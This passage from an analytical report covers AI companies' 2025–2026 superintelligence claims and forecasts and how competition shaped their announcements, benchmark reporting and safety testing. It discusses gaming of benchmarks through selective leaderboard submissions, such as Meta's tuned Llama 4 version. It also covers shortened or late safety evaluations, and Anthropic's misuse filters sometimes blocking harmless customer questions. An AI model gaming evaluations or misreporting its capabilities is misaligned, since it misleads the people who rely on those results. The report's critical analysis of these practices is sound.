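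Reaching the frontier is a loosely defined target, but Meta was still not among the leaders well after the year was up. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places.

The memo named eleven new researchers, seven of them from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the voice-AI company Sesame. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the losses to a burglary at home, according to *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI began revising its pay in response.

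The amounts Meta paid are less certain than headlines suggested. The most widely repeated figure, signing bonuses of $100 million, came from Altman (Fortune, 2025), who had an interest in making the offers look mercenary. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, publicly denied that he and two colleagues had received such bonuses. The Verge reported that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff that only a few senior people could expect that much, and not as a simple signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted an offer of about $250 million over four years. Meta did not confirm the amount.

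The largest confirmed sum was Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, which bought 49% of the company in the deal that brought Wang to Meta. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* describes the stake as a way to absorb a company's talent without taking control, because taking control might have attracted regulators.

Zuckerberg also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which investors then valued at $32 billion. Sutskever later confirmed that he had refused and that his co-founder Daniel Gross "in some sense said yes" by leaving for Meta. Gross was the only person from the company to do so.

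High pay did not keep every recruit at Meta. Wired reported in August that two had already gone back to OpenAI. Wang reorganised the division again that month, according to Fortune (2025). Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division in October, and in November Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's research laboratory in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company. A company that pays its rivals' employees to join it can learn the rivals' methods, but it also narrows everyone's lead, which is associated with more danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

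Zuckerberg explained the purpose of Meta's effort in a public letter of 30 July, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" because Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", but he gave no measurements. He predicted that each person would have a superintelligence that knew them deeply and helped them reach their own goals, and that glasses that see and hear what the wearer does would become people's main computers. He contrasted this with the aims of others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity "live on a dole of its output". He wrote that the rest of the decade would probably decide which path the technology took.

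VentureBeat took OpenAI to be a target of the remark. If so, it was unfair, because seven weeks earlier Altman had promised a superintelligence that would be "extremely personalized" and widely distributed. The remark does fit OpenAI's Charter, though, which defines AGI by the economically valuable work it can take over. om.co's *Decoding Zuck's Superintelligence Memo* (2025) described about a quarter of the letter as real strategy and the claim that superintelligence was in sight as inflated for competitive reasons. Siegler, a technology writer, read "personal superintelligence" as an attempt to take a rival's word and make it a brand.

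### Musk's forecasts for Grok

Musk made his 2025 forecasts in livestreams and posts on X rather than in a manifesto, and they were the easiest to check. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that at the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July, Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world" and "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". Musk thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, and added that if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

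Musk proposed judging Grok by its discoveries. According to Israel Hayom (2025), he said Grok might discover useful new technologies by the end of 2025 and would do so "no later than next year". He also said it might discover new physics in 2026 and would "almost certainly" do so within two years, by July 2027. This is a better test than most, because engineers and physicists can judge a discovery without trusting the company. By early December 2026, no recognised new technology or physical law had been credited to Grok. The technology Musk thought possible in 2025 had not appeared, and Grok had less than a month left to meet his 2026 deadline and seven months to meet his physics forecast. Musk was right that AI would soon make discoveries, but his competitors' models made the notable ones.

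On 17 September 2025, Elon Musk wrote that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, and that he had "never thought that before". In *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI*, TechRadar expected the model by the end of the year. Teslarati reported that in October Musk put the chance at "10% and rising", and wrote in another post that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". The two statements can't both be his estimate. If the chance is 10%, Grok 5 failing to reach AGI would prove little, since failure would be the likely outcome.

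Grok 5's release date slipped by at least most of a year. On 10 November 2026, Musk was still predicting what the model would do, as the International Business Times UK (November 2026) reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

### Narrower and slower versions

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted its own work on AGI until the companies renegotiated it on 28 October 2025. Nine days later Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now ran Microsoft's AI division, announced a new team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He defined superintelligence much as Bostrom does but proposed instead to build systems for particular fields, with limited autonomy, that would stay under human control. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at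 all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

Suleyman's reason was that nobody knows how to contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and that every developer would have to succeed at this, permanently. A system that only diagnoses disease poses a smaller problem, but like a chess program, it is too narrow to be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Suleyman admitted that less safe designs might develop faster, so his approach could lose to them unless companies and governments coordinated.

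He expected "medical superintelligence" in the next few years and, unusually, supported his prediction with a test result. Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, while doctors solved about 20% at best. The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the comparison favored the system. The top score also came from a version running on OpenAI's o3 model, so in 2025 the best evidence for Microsoft's separate path still depended on OpenAI.

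Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in that race. These accounts can both be true, because Microsoft was behind on general models and had found a safer area in which to compete.

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Safe Superintelligence still planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, and Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race". But he said progress might take a long time, and he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI working to prepare for it, because reading essays about it is not enough. Even under the original plan, he said, he would release the system gradually.

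Sutskever also redefined the goal as a mind that can learn any job, like a brilliant 15-year-old, rather than one that knows everything from the start. It would learn medicine or programming at work. He expected such a learner in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He wanted it to care about all sentient life, but Patel objected that most sentient beings might then be AIs, so humans could be a small minority of those it cared about. Sutskever accepted that caring about all sentient life might not be the best criterion. He said it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how.

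This account suits SSI, which had $3 billion. Patel noted that OpenAI reportedly spent more than that each year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that rivals spread their computing power over products and many lines of research, and that the important ideas of the past needed few chips. He conceded that more computing power helps build the best system. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion in August 2026, and an investor had said that a first model would appear that month. The company had published no research and had no product or revenue as of 26 August, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

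### The definitions compared

| Company | What it said it would build | Who benefits | Date given | Test offered | Rivals criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superintelligence, without a definition | Everyone, through cheap and wide access | New insights in 2026, robots in 2027, superintelligence by about 2035 | None for superintelligence | Competitors who attack the company in the lead |
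| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | Humanity, with democracies in front | Late 2026 or early 2027 | A list of abilities | Authoritarian states, above all China |
| Google DeepMind | AGI, equal to the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks | Humanity, largely through science | Plausible by 2030 | Comparison with skilled adults | Companies that claim PhD-level models |
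| Meta | "Personal superintelligence", without a definition | Individuals | Frontier models by about mid-2026 | None | Companies that would automate all work centrally |
| xAI | AI better than PhDs at everything, then AGI | Humanity, "most likely" | New technology by end of 2026, new physics by July 2027 | A discovery | All other models, as less intelligent |
| Microsoft | Superhuman systems for particular fields | People, who stay in control | Medicine "in the next few years" | Diagnosis of hard cases | Companies racing to AGI |
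| Safe Superintelligence | A mind that can learn any job | All sentient life | 2030 to 2045 | None | Companies caught in the market's "rat race" |

None of the forecast dates that had passed by December 2026 was for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The companies' short-term forecasts were about agents, discoveries and new models, while they predicted superintelligence for the 2030s or gave it no date. A short-term forecast coming true is therefore not evidence that the long-term one will.

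Most of the definitions describe something the company was already well placed to sell. OpenAI had more than 300 million weekly users at the start of 2025 and charged many of them a monthly subscription, so a cheap, personalised superintelligence for everyone is a better version of its existing product. Meta sells smart glasses, and an assistant that sees what its owner sees needs such a device. Meta earns its money from advertising, over $40 billion a quarter, and knows more about people's tastes than about their work. Zuckerberg does not mention advertising in his letter, and PPC Land found that he also left it out of a later 6,500-word letter. Analysts told Fortune that Meta's investors saw superintelligence as a means to sell more ads.

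Other companies fit the pattern less closely. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which might well pay for a data centre full of expert workers. Microsoft already sells software to hospitals. Musk owns companies that make rockets and cars, and plans to put Grok into Tesla's humanoid robots, so new technologies would be worth more to him than to most people. Google can accept a later date for superintelligence because its search business funds the work in the meantime.

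A defender of the companies would answer that the differences reflect a real political disagreement about who should hold power, which market research could not resolve. Suppose a landlord asks a superintelligence to find the highest rent each tenant would pay before moving out. Zuckerberg's principle would let the landlord decide what the system is for, and the tenants' best protection would be to have systems of their own. Altman would let the landlord use it freely within broad limits set by society. Suleyman would build a system that might not be able to do the job. Sutskever would build one that cared about the tenants too.

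There is evidence that some of the positions are sincere. Suleyman argued for containment in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, before he joined Microsoft, and Sutskever turned down a fortune. Other positions changed as business interests changed. In July 2024 Zuckerberg presented open models as the protection against concentrated power. A year later, when Meta had committed billions to new models, he wrote that it would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The best test of a principle is probably whether a company keeps it when doing so hurts its business, and in 2025 few of the companies had yet given up much for theirs.

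### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry; and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, did not sign this one.

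Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement had no time limit, and it applied to systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This matches the strict definition of superintelligence, but the companies use the word more loosely. Under such a ban, Microsoft could keep building its medical systems, and Meta could sell an assistant called "personal superintelligence" if it were no better than the best human experts. A laboratory that called its work AGI could be in breach if its systems met the strict definition.

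The statement was too short to settle how a ban would work. It did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how a regulator could tell that a system was about to cross the line. Researchers may also need to study very capable systems to agree that such systems are safe. Supporters can reply that developers of drugs and reactors face the same problem and work through it in stages, getting outside permission at each one. On the second condition, a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, or ever. An advocate commissioned the poll, and few respondents can have thought much about the subject, but the companies had no better evidence of consent. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses them of deploying very dangerous technology without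 asking the public.

### Whether the idea serves its sellers

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence comes from "particular corridors of power" and has little to do with scientific consensus. He says the people who warn most loudly about it are the ones building it. In his view, by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of debate, they turn questions about working conditions, biased algorithms and corporate accountability into puzzles about machine minds. They also cast themselves as reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and few decision-makers. He writes that a warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by an algorithm gets less protection than the public gets against systems that don't exist.

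The argument about guardians fits the record of the companies' founders, who repeatedly concluded that dangerous technology was safest with them, but it fits the texts of 2025 less well. Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk focused mostly on abundance that year, and the louder warnings came from people like Hinton and Bengio, who were asking for a ban. Anyone trying to attract investment and avoid regulation would be unlikely to want one.

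O'Sullivan argues that governments neglect present harms in favor of future ones, and cites as evidence President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its heaviest duties on developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, freeing those companies from obligations that applied mainly to them. Even if warnings about superintelligence were meant to keep regulation light, they had first led to some rules that large developers would have had to follow.

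His claims about motives are better supported than his claims about the technology. Several forecasts made in 2025 by people who stood to profit from them turned out to be right, including Altman's about new insights, so a reader could not have told the true forecasts from the false ones by asking who stood to gain.

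## How competition affected announcements and safety testing, 2025 to early 2026

Between early 2025 and early 2026, the leading developers made several claims about their existing models that they later had to defend or withdraw. Such claims are riskier for a company than forecasts about the 2030s, because outsiders can often check them within days. The developers also shortened some safety tests, published some safety reports weeks late, and rewrote their rules on when they would hold a model back. A rival had often just released a strong model, but that doesn't prove the rival was the reason.

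The best evidence that competition caused a decision is a public statement or internal document in which the company gives competition as the reason. A press report based on people who know the company's plans is weaker evidence. Timing is the weakest, because half a dozen developers each release something every few months, so nearly every announcement comes soon after a rival's.

### Gold medals at the mathematical olympiad

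The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. More than 600 competed in Australia in July 2025, according to The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter. For the first time, the organisers worked officially with some AI developers. Olympiad judges marked these companies' answers, and the organisers asked the companies to publish their results on 28 July, as GDN Online reported. That was nine days after the closing ceremony.

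OpenAI was not one of these companies. It gave the problems to an experimental model under the students' time limits, asked former medallists to mark the answers, and announced a gold-medal score on Saturday 19 July. Google DeepMind announced the same score on Monday 21 July. Each model solved five of the six problems, but the olympiad's president confirmed only DeepMind's result of 35 points out of 42, according to The Independent.

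An argument followed over when the labs should have announced their results. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that a board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did. Hassabis wrote that DeepMind had waited longer because it respected the board's "original request" that labs wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. Willison collected both statements. In Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025), an olympiad coordinator contradicts Brown, saying that OpenAI posted before the ceremony.

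The accounts are consistent except on that last point. The organisers asked the companies cooperating with them to wait until 28 July before announcing their results, so OpenAI may have done everything its one contact asked. It still got the first headlines, ahead of companies that had agreed to official marking and waited for it.

Only the timing suggests that OpenAI published on the Saturday to beat Google, and no document or source confirms it. There is better evidence that Google reacted to OpenAI. Creative Collaboration reports that DeepMind had prepared its announcement for the agreed date and brought it forward because of OpenAI's. The organisers gave permission, but by then OpenAI had already published. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, kept to 28 July.

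The hurry deprived the public of some information, since OpenAI made its claim without independent marking and nobody outside either company could try the models. But there was less to learn than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved.

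### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work on science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open. Fortune (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks them, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

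Weil deleted the post. A tool that finds forgotten proofs is useful to mathematicians, and OpenAI could have announced it as that if someone had written to Bloom first.

There is very little evidence that competition caused this error, although it is often listed among the race's effects on companies. OpenAI was not clearly responding to a rival's announcement, and no source describes pressure to post. Misreading a web page is enough to explain the mistake. Competition is easier to see in how rivals reacted. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", and LeCun, then still at Meta, joined in the criticism. Rivals have good reason to publicise each other's errors, so a false claim about a checkable result does not last long.

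### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, which was first reported by The Information, a technology news site. According to Bloomberg's own sources in *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. Three years earlier, Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025).

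OpenAI's internal memo about a competitive threat is among the strongest kinds of evidence of motive, although outsiders have seen it only through reporters. It shows that competition changed what OpenAI's staff worked on. It is less certain that competition also changed the release date of the company's next model, GPT-5.2.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It had planned the release for later that month but moved it forward because of competitors, according to The Verge's sources, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the release was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

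Simo and the unnamed sources could both be right. A new frontier model takes more than ten days to build, so the work must have begun long before the memo, but OpenAI could easily have moved the launch to an earlier date. If it did, it gained less than three weeks. None of these reports mentions a safety test that OpenAI dropped to launch sooner, and it published safety results along with the model. The employees who wanted more time may have been worried about the model's quality rather than its dangers.

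Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. OpenAI had therefore rearranged its work around a threat that it soon considered smaller. A rumour about Anthropic had similarly led OpenAI to hurry out ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Picking the best of many scores

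In 2025 the ranking that companies most liked to quote came from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns millions of votes into scores. Only the gap between two scores matters, and a lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

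A score from a limited number of votes is partly luck, so a company that can take the test repeatedly in private can pick a lucky score. Suppose it enters the same model five times under five names. The model's true score is 1200, but each measurement is typically off by about 10 points. The website might return 1188, 1205, 1196, 1214 and 1197. These average 1200, but the public sees 1214 if the company publishes only its best result. On average, the best of five such scores is 12 points too high, the best of ten is 15 too high and the best of 27 is 20 too high.

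In practice, the versions of a model that a company enters differ in quality. If their true scores also vary by about 15 points, the best of 27 will on average score 36 points above the typical version. About 25 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and the other 11 are luck. A model with a 36-point lead wins only 55% of the votes, but on a crowded leaderboard the lead can move it up several places.

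Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies were privately testing many versions of a model at once on LMArena and publishing only the one they chose. LMArena let certain companies do this but had not announced it as a policy. The researchers studied 2 million LMArena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the secretly tested models, they also collected a sample of comparisons between January and March 2025 and used the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month, just before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from universities.

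The researchers then tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models in between. The gap is well within the margin of error, yet a company could have published only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The researchers' estimate of the total benefit is less reliable. They report in one place that testing ten versions adds about 100 points in simulations, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. The gain depends heavily on how much the versions differ. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, whose models ranked well below the leaders', and they began the study after noticing that the website showed Cohere's models to fewer visitors. They disclosed this, and anyone can independently check the arithmetic of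 picking the best score.

LMArena replied within days that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. It compared the argument to complaining that basketball's best three-point shooter is only the luckiest of many equal players, when he is actually better. It also said that it publishes scores only for models that developers release, and that testing several versions helps developers learn what people like.

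The reply is right about the 25 points in the example but wrong about the 11. New votes after the release should gradually remove the luck, but by then the company has already had the publicity. The larger problem is that a company can make a real gain by getting better at pleasing the website's visitors, without building a much better model. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of a model's training data that came from the website from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built to resemble the website rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed little benefit. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the website's data.

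When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made this clearer and that its interpretation of the leaderboard's policy did not match what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd. Meta responded that it experiments with many custom versions, and denied training Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks.

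LeCun left after a falling-out, but his account matches what LMArena had found, so there is little doubt about the practice. The motive is harder to establish. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that outdid Meta's, and The Information reported that Meta set up "war rooms" to study it. Meta was clearly under pressure from a rival, but nobody has produced a message showing that it chose the flattering version for that reason.

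Singh and colleagues found a stronger sign of competition in the dates. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model retook the lead a day later. Training a model takes much longer than a day, so Google almost certainly had several versions ready and released one when it needed to regain first place. This inference rests only on timing, but a one-day gap is much harder to explain as coincidence than a one-month gap.

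### Shorter tests and late safety reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) recounts that the newspaper's eight sources, who were OpenAI employees and outside testers, blamed the pressure to keep a competitive edge. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

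OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Days later, it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was building automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence" of releases, while experts continued to examine some models in depth. GPT-4 had also been a large advance after a long gap, while many 2025 models were small improvements on earlier ones.

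But some dangers take time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release that April, and wrote publicly that this was a relatively short time. Three weeks is longer than "days", but METR's statement supports the general complaint about short testing periods, and it comes from a named organisation that wants to keep working with OpenAI.

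The change fits the formal model of AI races, in which a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. OpenAI had a comfortable lead when it tested GPT-4 and only a small one in 2025. But two data points from one company can't confirm a theory, and OpenAI's models, methods and staff had also changed between them.

A developer usually reports its safety tests in a system card (Google and xAI call theirs model cards). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. It said the release was "experimental" and the card would follow when the model became generally available. But within days it had opened the model to users of its free app. A short card appeared on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments that it and other companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google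 said it was keeping them.

xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities before the release, but until August outsiders couldn't see the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public. One of them, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, called the omission reckless, while conceding that his own company and others had faults in this area too.

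On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day it promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Because OpenAI itself decides which of its models are frontier models, it could withhold findings on any other model without breaking that promise.

None of the three companies, and no insider, has said that competition delayed the reports. Almost every model launches into a crowded market, so launching into one is weak evidence that competition caused the delays. A simpler explanation is that reports take staff time to write, and there was no legal penalty for publishing late because no American law required a report in 2025. A company that publishes late may still have run all its tests, but during the weeks when most people first try the model, they have to take the company's word that it is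 safe.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The companies wrote competition into their rules. On 15 April 2025, five days after the Financial Times' report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, which sets out the safeguards required for different model abilities. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

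The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is narrower. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released such a system. It could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" against that kind of danger, but only if it finds that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly says it is making the change. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to back this up, which OpenAI says is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

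How far the clause could lower safeguards depends on who else is in the race. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 5. OpenAI could go down to 6. A rival with the same clause could not go lower in response, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger, so the two companies could not keep pulling each other down. But if a newcomer arrived with safeguards rated 2, both could fall to 3. The least careful developer therefore determines how low every company with the clause can go. The condition about overall risk would do little to prevent this, because the more dangerous the newcomer's model is, the less OpenAI's own would add to the danger.

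Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, singled out the clause. A defender could answer that withholding a safe-enough product protects nobody while a worse one is freely available. That argument is reasonable for dangers that any one model can cause, such as help with a weapon, but less convincing for dangers that grow with the number of capable systems in use.

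Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar provisions before OpenAI did. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* how it changed. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and in October 2024 Anthropic widened it to any competitor about to pass one of its danger thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers believed that Anthropic had committed to stop regardless of what others did.

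Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment on 24 February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

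Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic also had reasons other than competition for its new policy. In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Some of the strongest security measures for later models might also be impossible for any company acting alone. Williams and Freund explain that if a rule requires a company to halt its business when it declares a model dangerous, the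 people who run the tests will feel pressure to declare the model safe.

Anthropic's new policy still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. The policy makes no promise for the case where a careless rival is close behind. That is probably the most dangerous case, and in a tight race it is also the most likely. OpenAI's Charter has the opposite gap, since its promise to stop competing applies only when another developer is ahead.

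In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which nobody had doubted. The old policy had been valuable because Anthropic used it to tell staff, customers and rivals in advance that it would pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, then came to think that honesty about Anthropic's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. They mainly worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also preferred that Anthropic break its commitments openly rather than silently, but he concluded that it had basically given up on hard limits and would rely on arguments it found reasonable.

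On 14 May 2025, Anthropic loosened its next security standard by amending a footnote, so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not mention competitors. The original standard may have been unrealistic, but loosening it so soon before applying it invites suspicion, as it would at OpenAI or xAI.

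### Grading the causes

| Case | Rival's earlier move | Company's explanation | Evidence that competition was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad result, 19 July 2025 | Google and others had entered officially | It waited for the ceremony, as asked | Timing |
| Google's olympiad result, a week early, 21 July 2025 | OpenAI's announcement | The organisers gave permission | Press report |
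| OpenAI's Erdős claim, October 2025 | None in particular | A misunderstanding | None |
| OpenAI's change of priorities, 1 December 2025 | Gemini 3 | ChatGPT needed urgent work | Internal memo, seen by reporters |
| Earlier launch of GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 | Not a direct result of the code red | Press report, which OpenAI disputes |
| Meta's special version of Llama 4, April 2025 | DeepSeek's open model | It tries many custom versions | Timing; the practice itself is well established |
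| OpenAI's shorter tests, April 2025 | Strong models from several rivals | Automation saves time | Press report with eight sources |
| Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Frequent launches by rivals | Google: the release was experimental. xAI: none for the delay | Timing |
| OpenAI's competitor clause, April 2025 | None needed | A careless rival would limit what its own safeguards achieve | Admission |
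| Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause, February 2026 | None needed | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Admission |

The admissions concern rules for the future, while the evidence that companies actually cut tests comes from unnamed people or is inferred from dates. Grades like these also favor companies that disclose less. Anthropic explained its change at length, which provided evidence against it, whereas xAI said little about its missing model card, so the only evidence is a date. This difference in disclosure doesn't show that competition affects Anthropic more.

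### Models that companies delayed or held back

Companies sometimes delayed releases for safety testing despite the competition. OpenAI had planned to release a model with open weights in the early summer of 2025. On 11 July Altman postponed it for the second time to run more safety tests, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The delay was uncomfortable because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful open model the same day. OpenAI's researchers used part of the time to retrain the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. They concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk, and OpenAI released the original model on 5 August.

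Only the timing suggests that OpenAI delayed its model because Moonshot's was better and its own needed work. Timing alone is too weak to show that a company rushed, so it is also too weak to deny OpenAI credit for patience.

In February 2025, OpenAI kept the model behind its "deep research" tool out of its service for software developers while it studied whether people could use the model to persuade others on a large scale. In April, it removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework covered, arguing that persuasion should be handled in other ways, including through its rules on political use. In June, it began selling the model to developers, though it never said that one decision had led to the next.

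Both delays did OpenAI little harm. The open model was free, so waiting hurt the company's prestige rather than its sales, and ChatGPT subscribers could use deep research throughout. Anthropic accepted a more lasting burden in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons, even though it had not established that the model required them. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers. In April 2026, less than two months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at hacking.

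## Efforts to secure and restrict chip supply, 2024 to 2026

A developer can pull ahead of its rivals by getting more computing power or by leaving them with less. In 2017 Sutskever suggested that OpenAI might do both by getting exclusive access to Cerebras' chips. By 2026 the sums involved had grown from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and critics accused OpenAI and Musk in particular of trying to keep hardware from others. Musk seems to have tried to force his way into a rival's deal. There is much weaker evidence for the more popular accusation, that OpenAI hoarded the world's memory chips.

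### Processors, memory and factories

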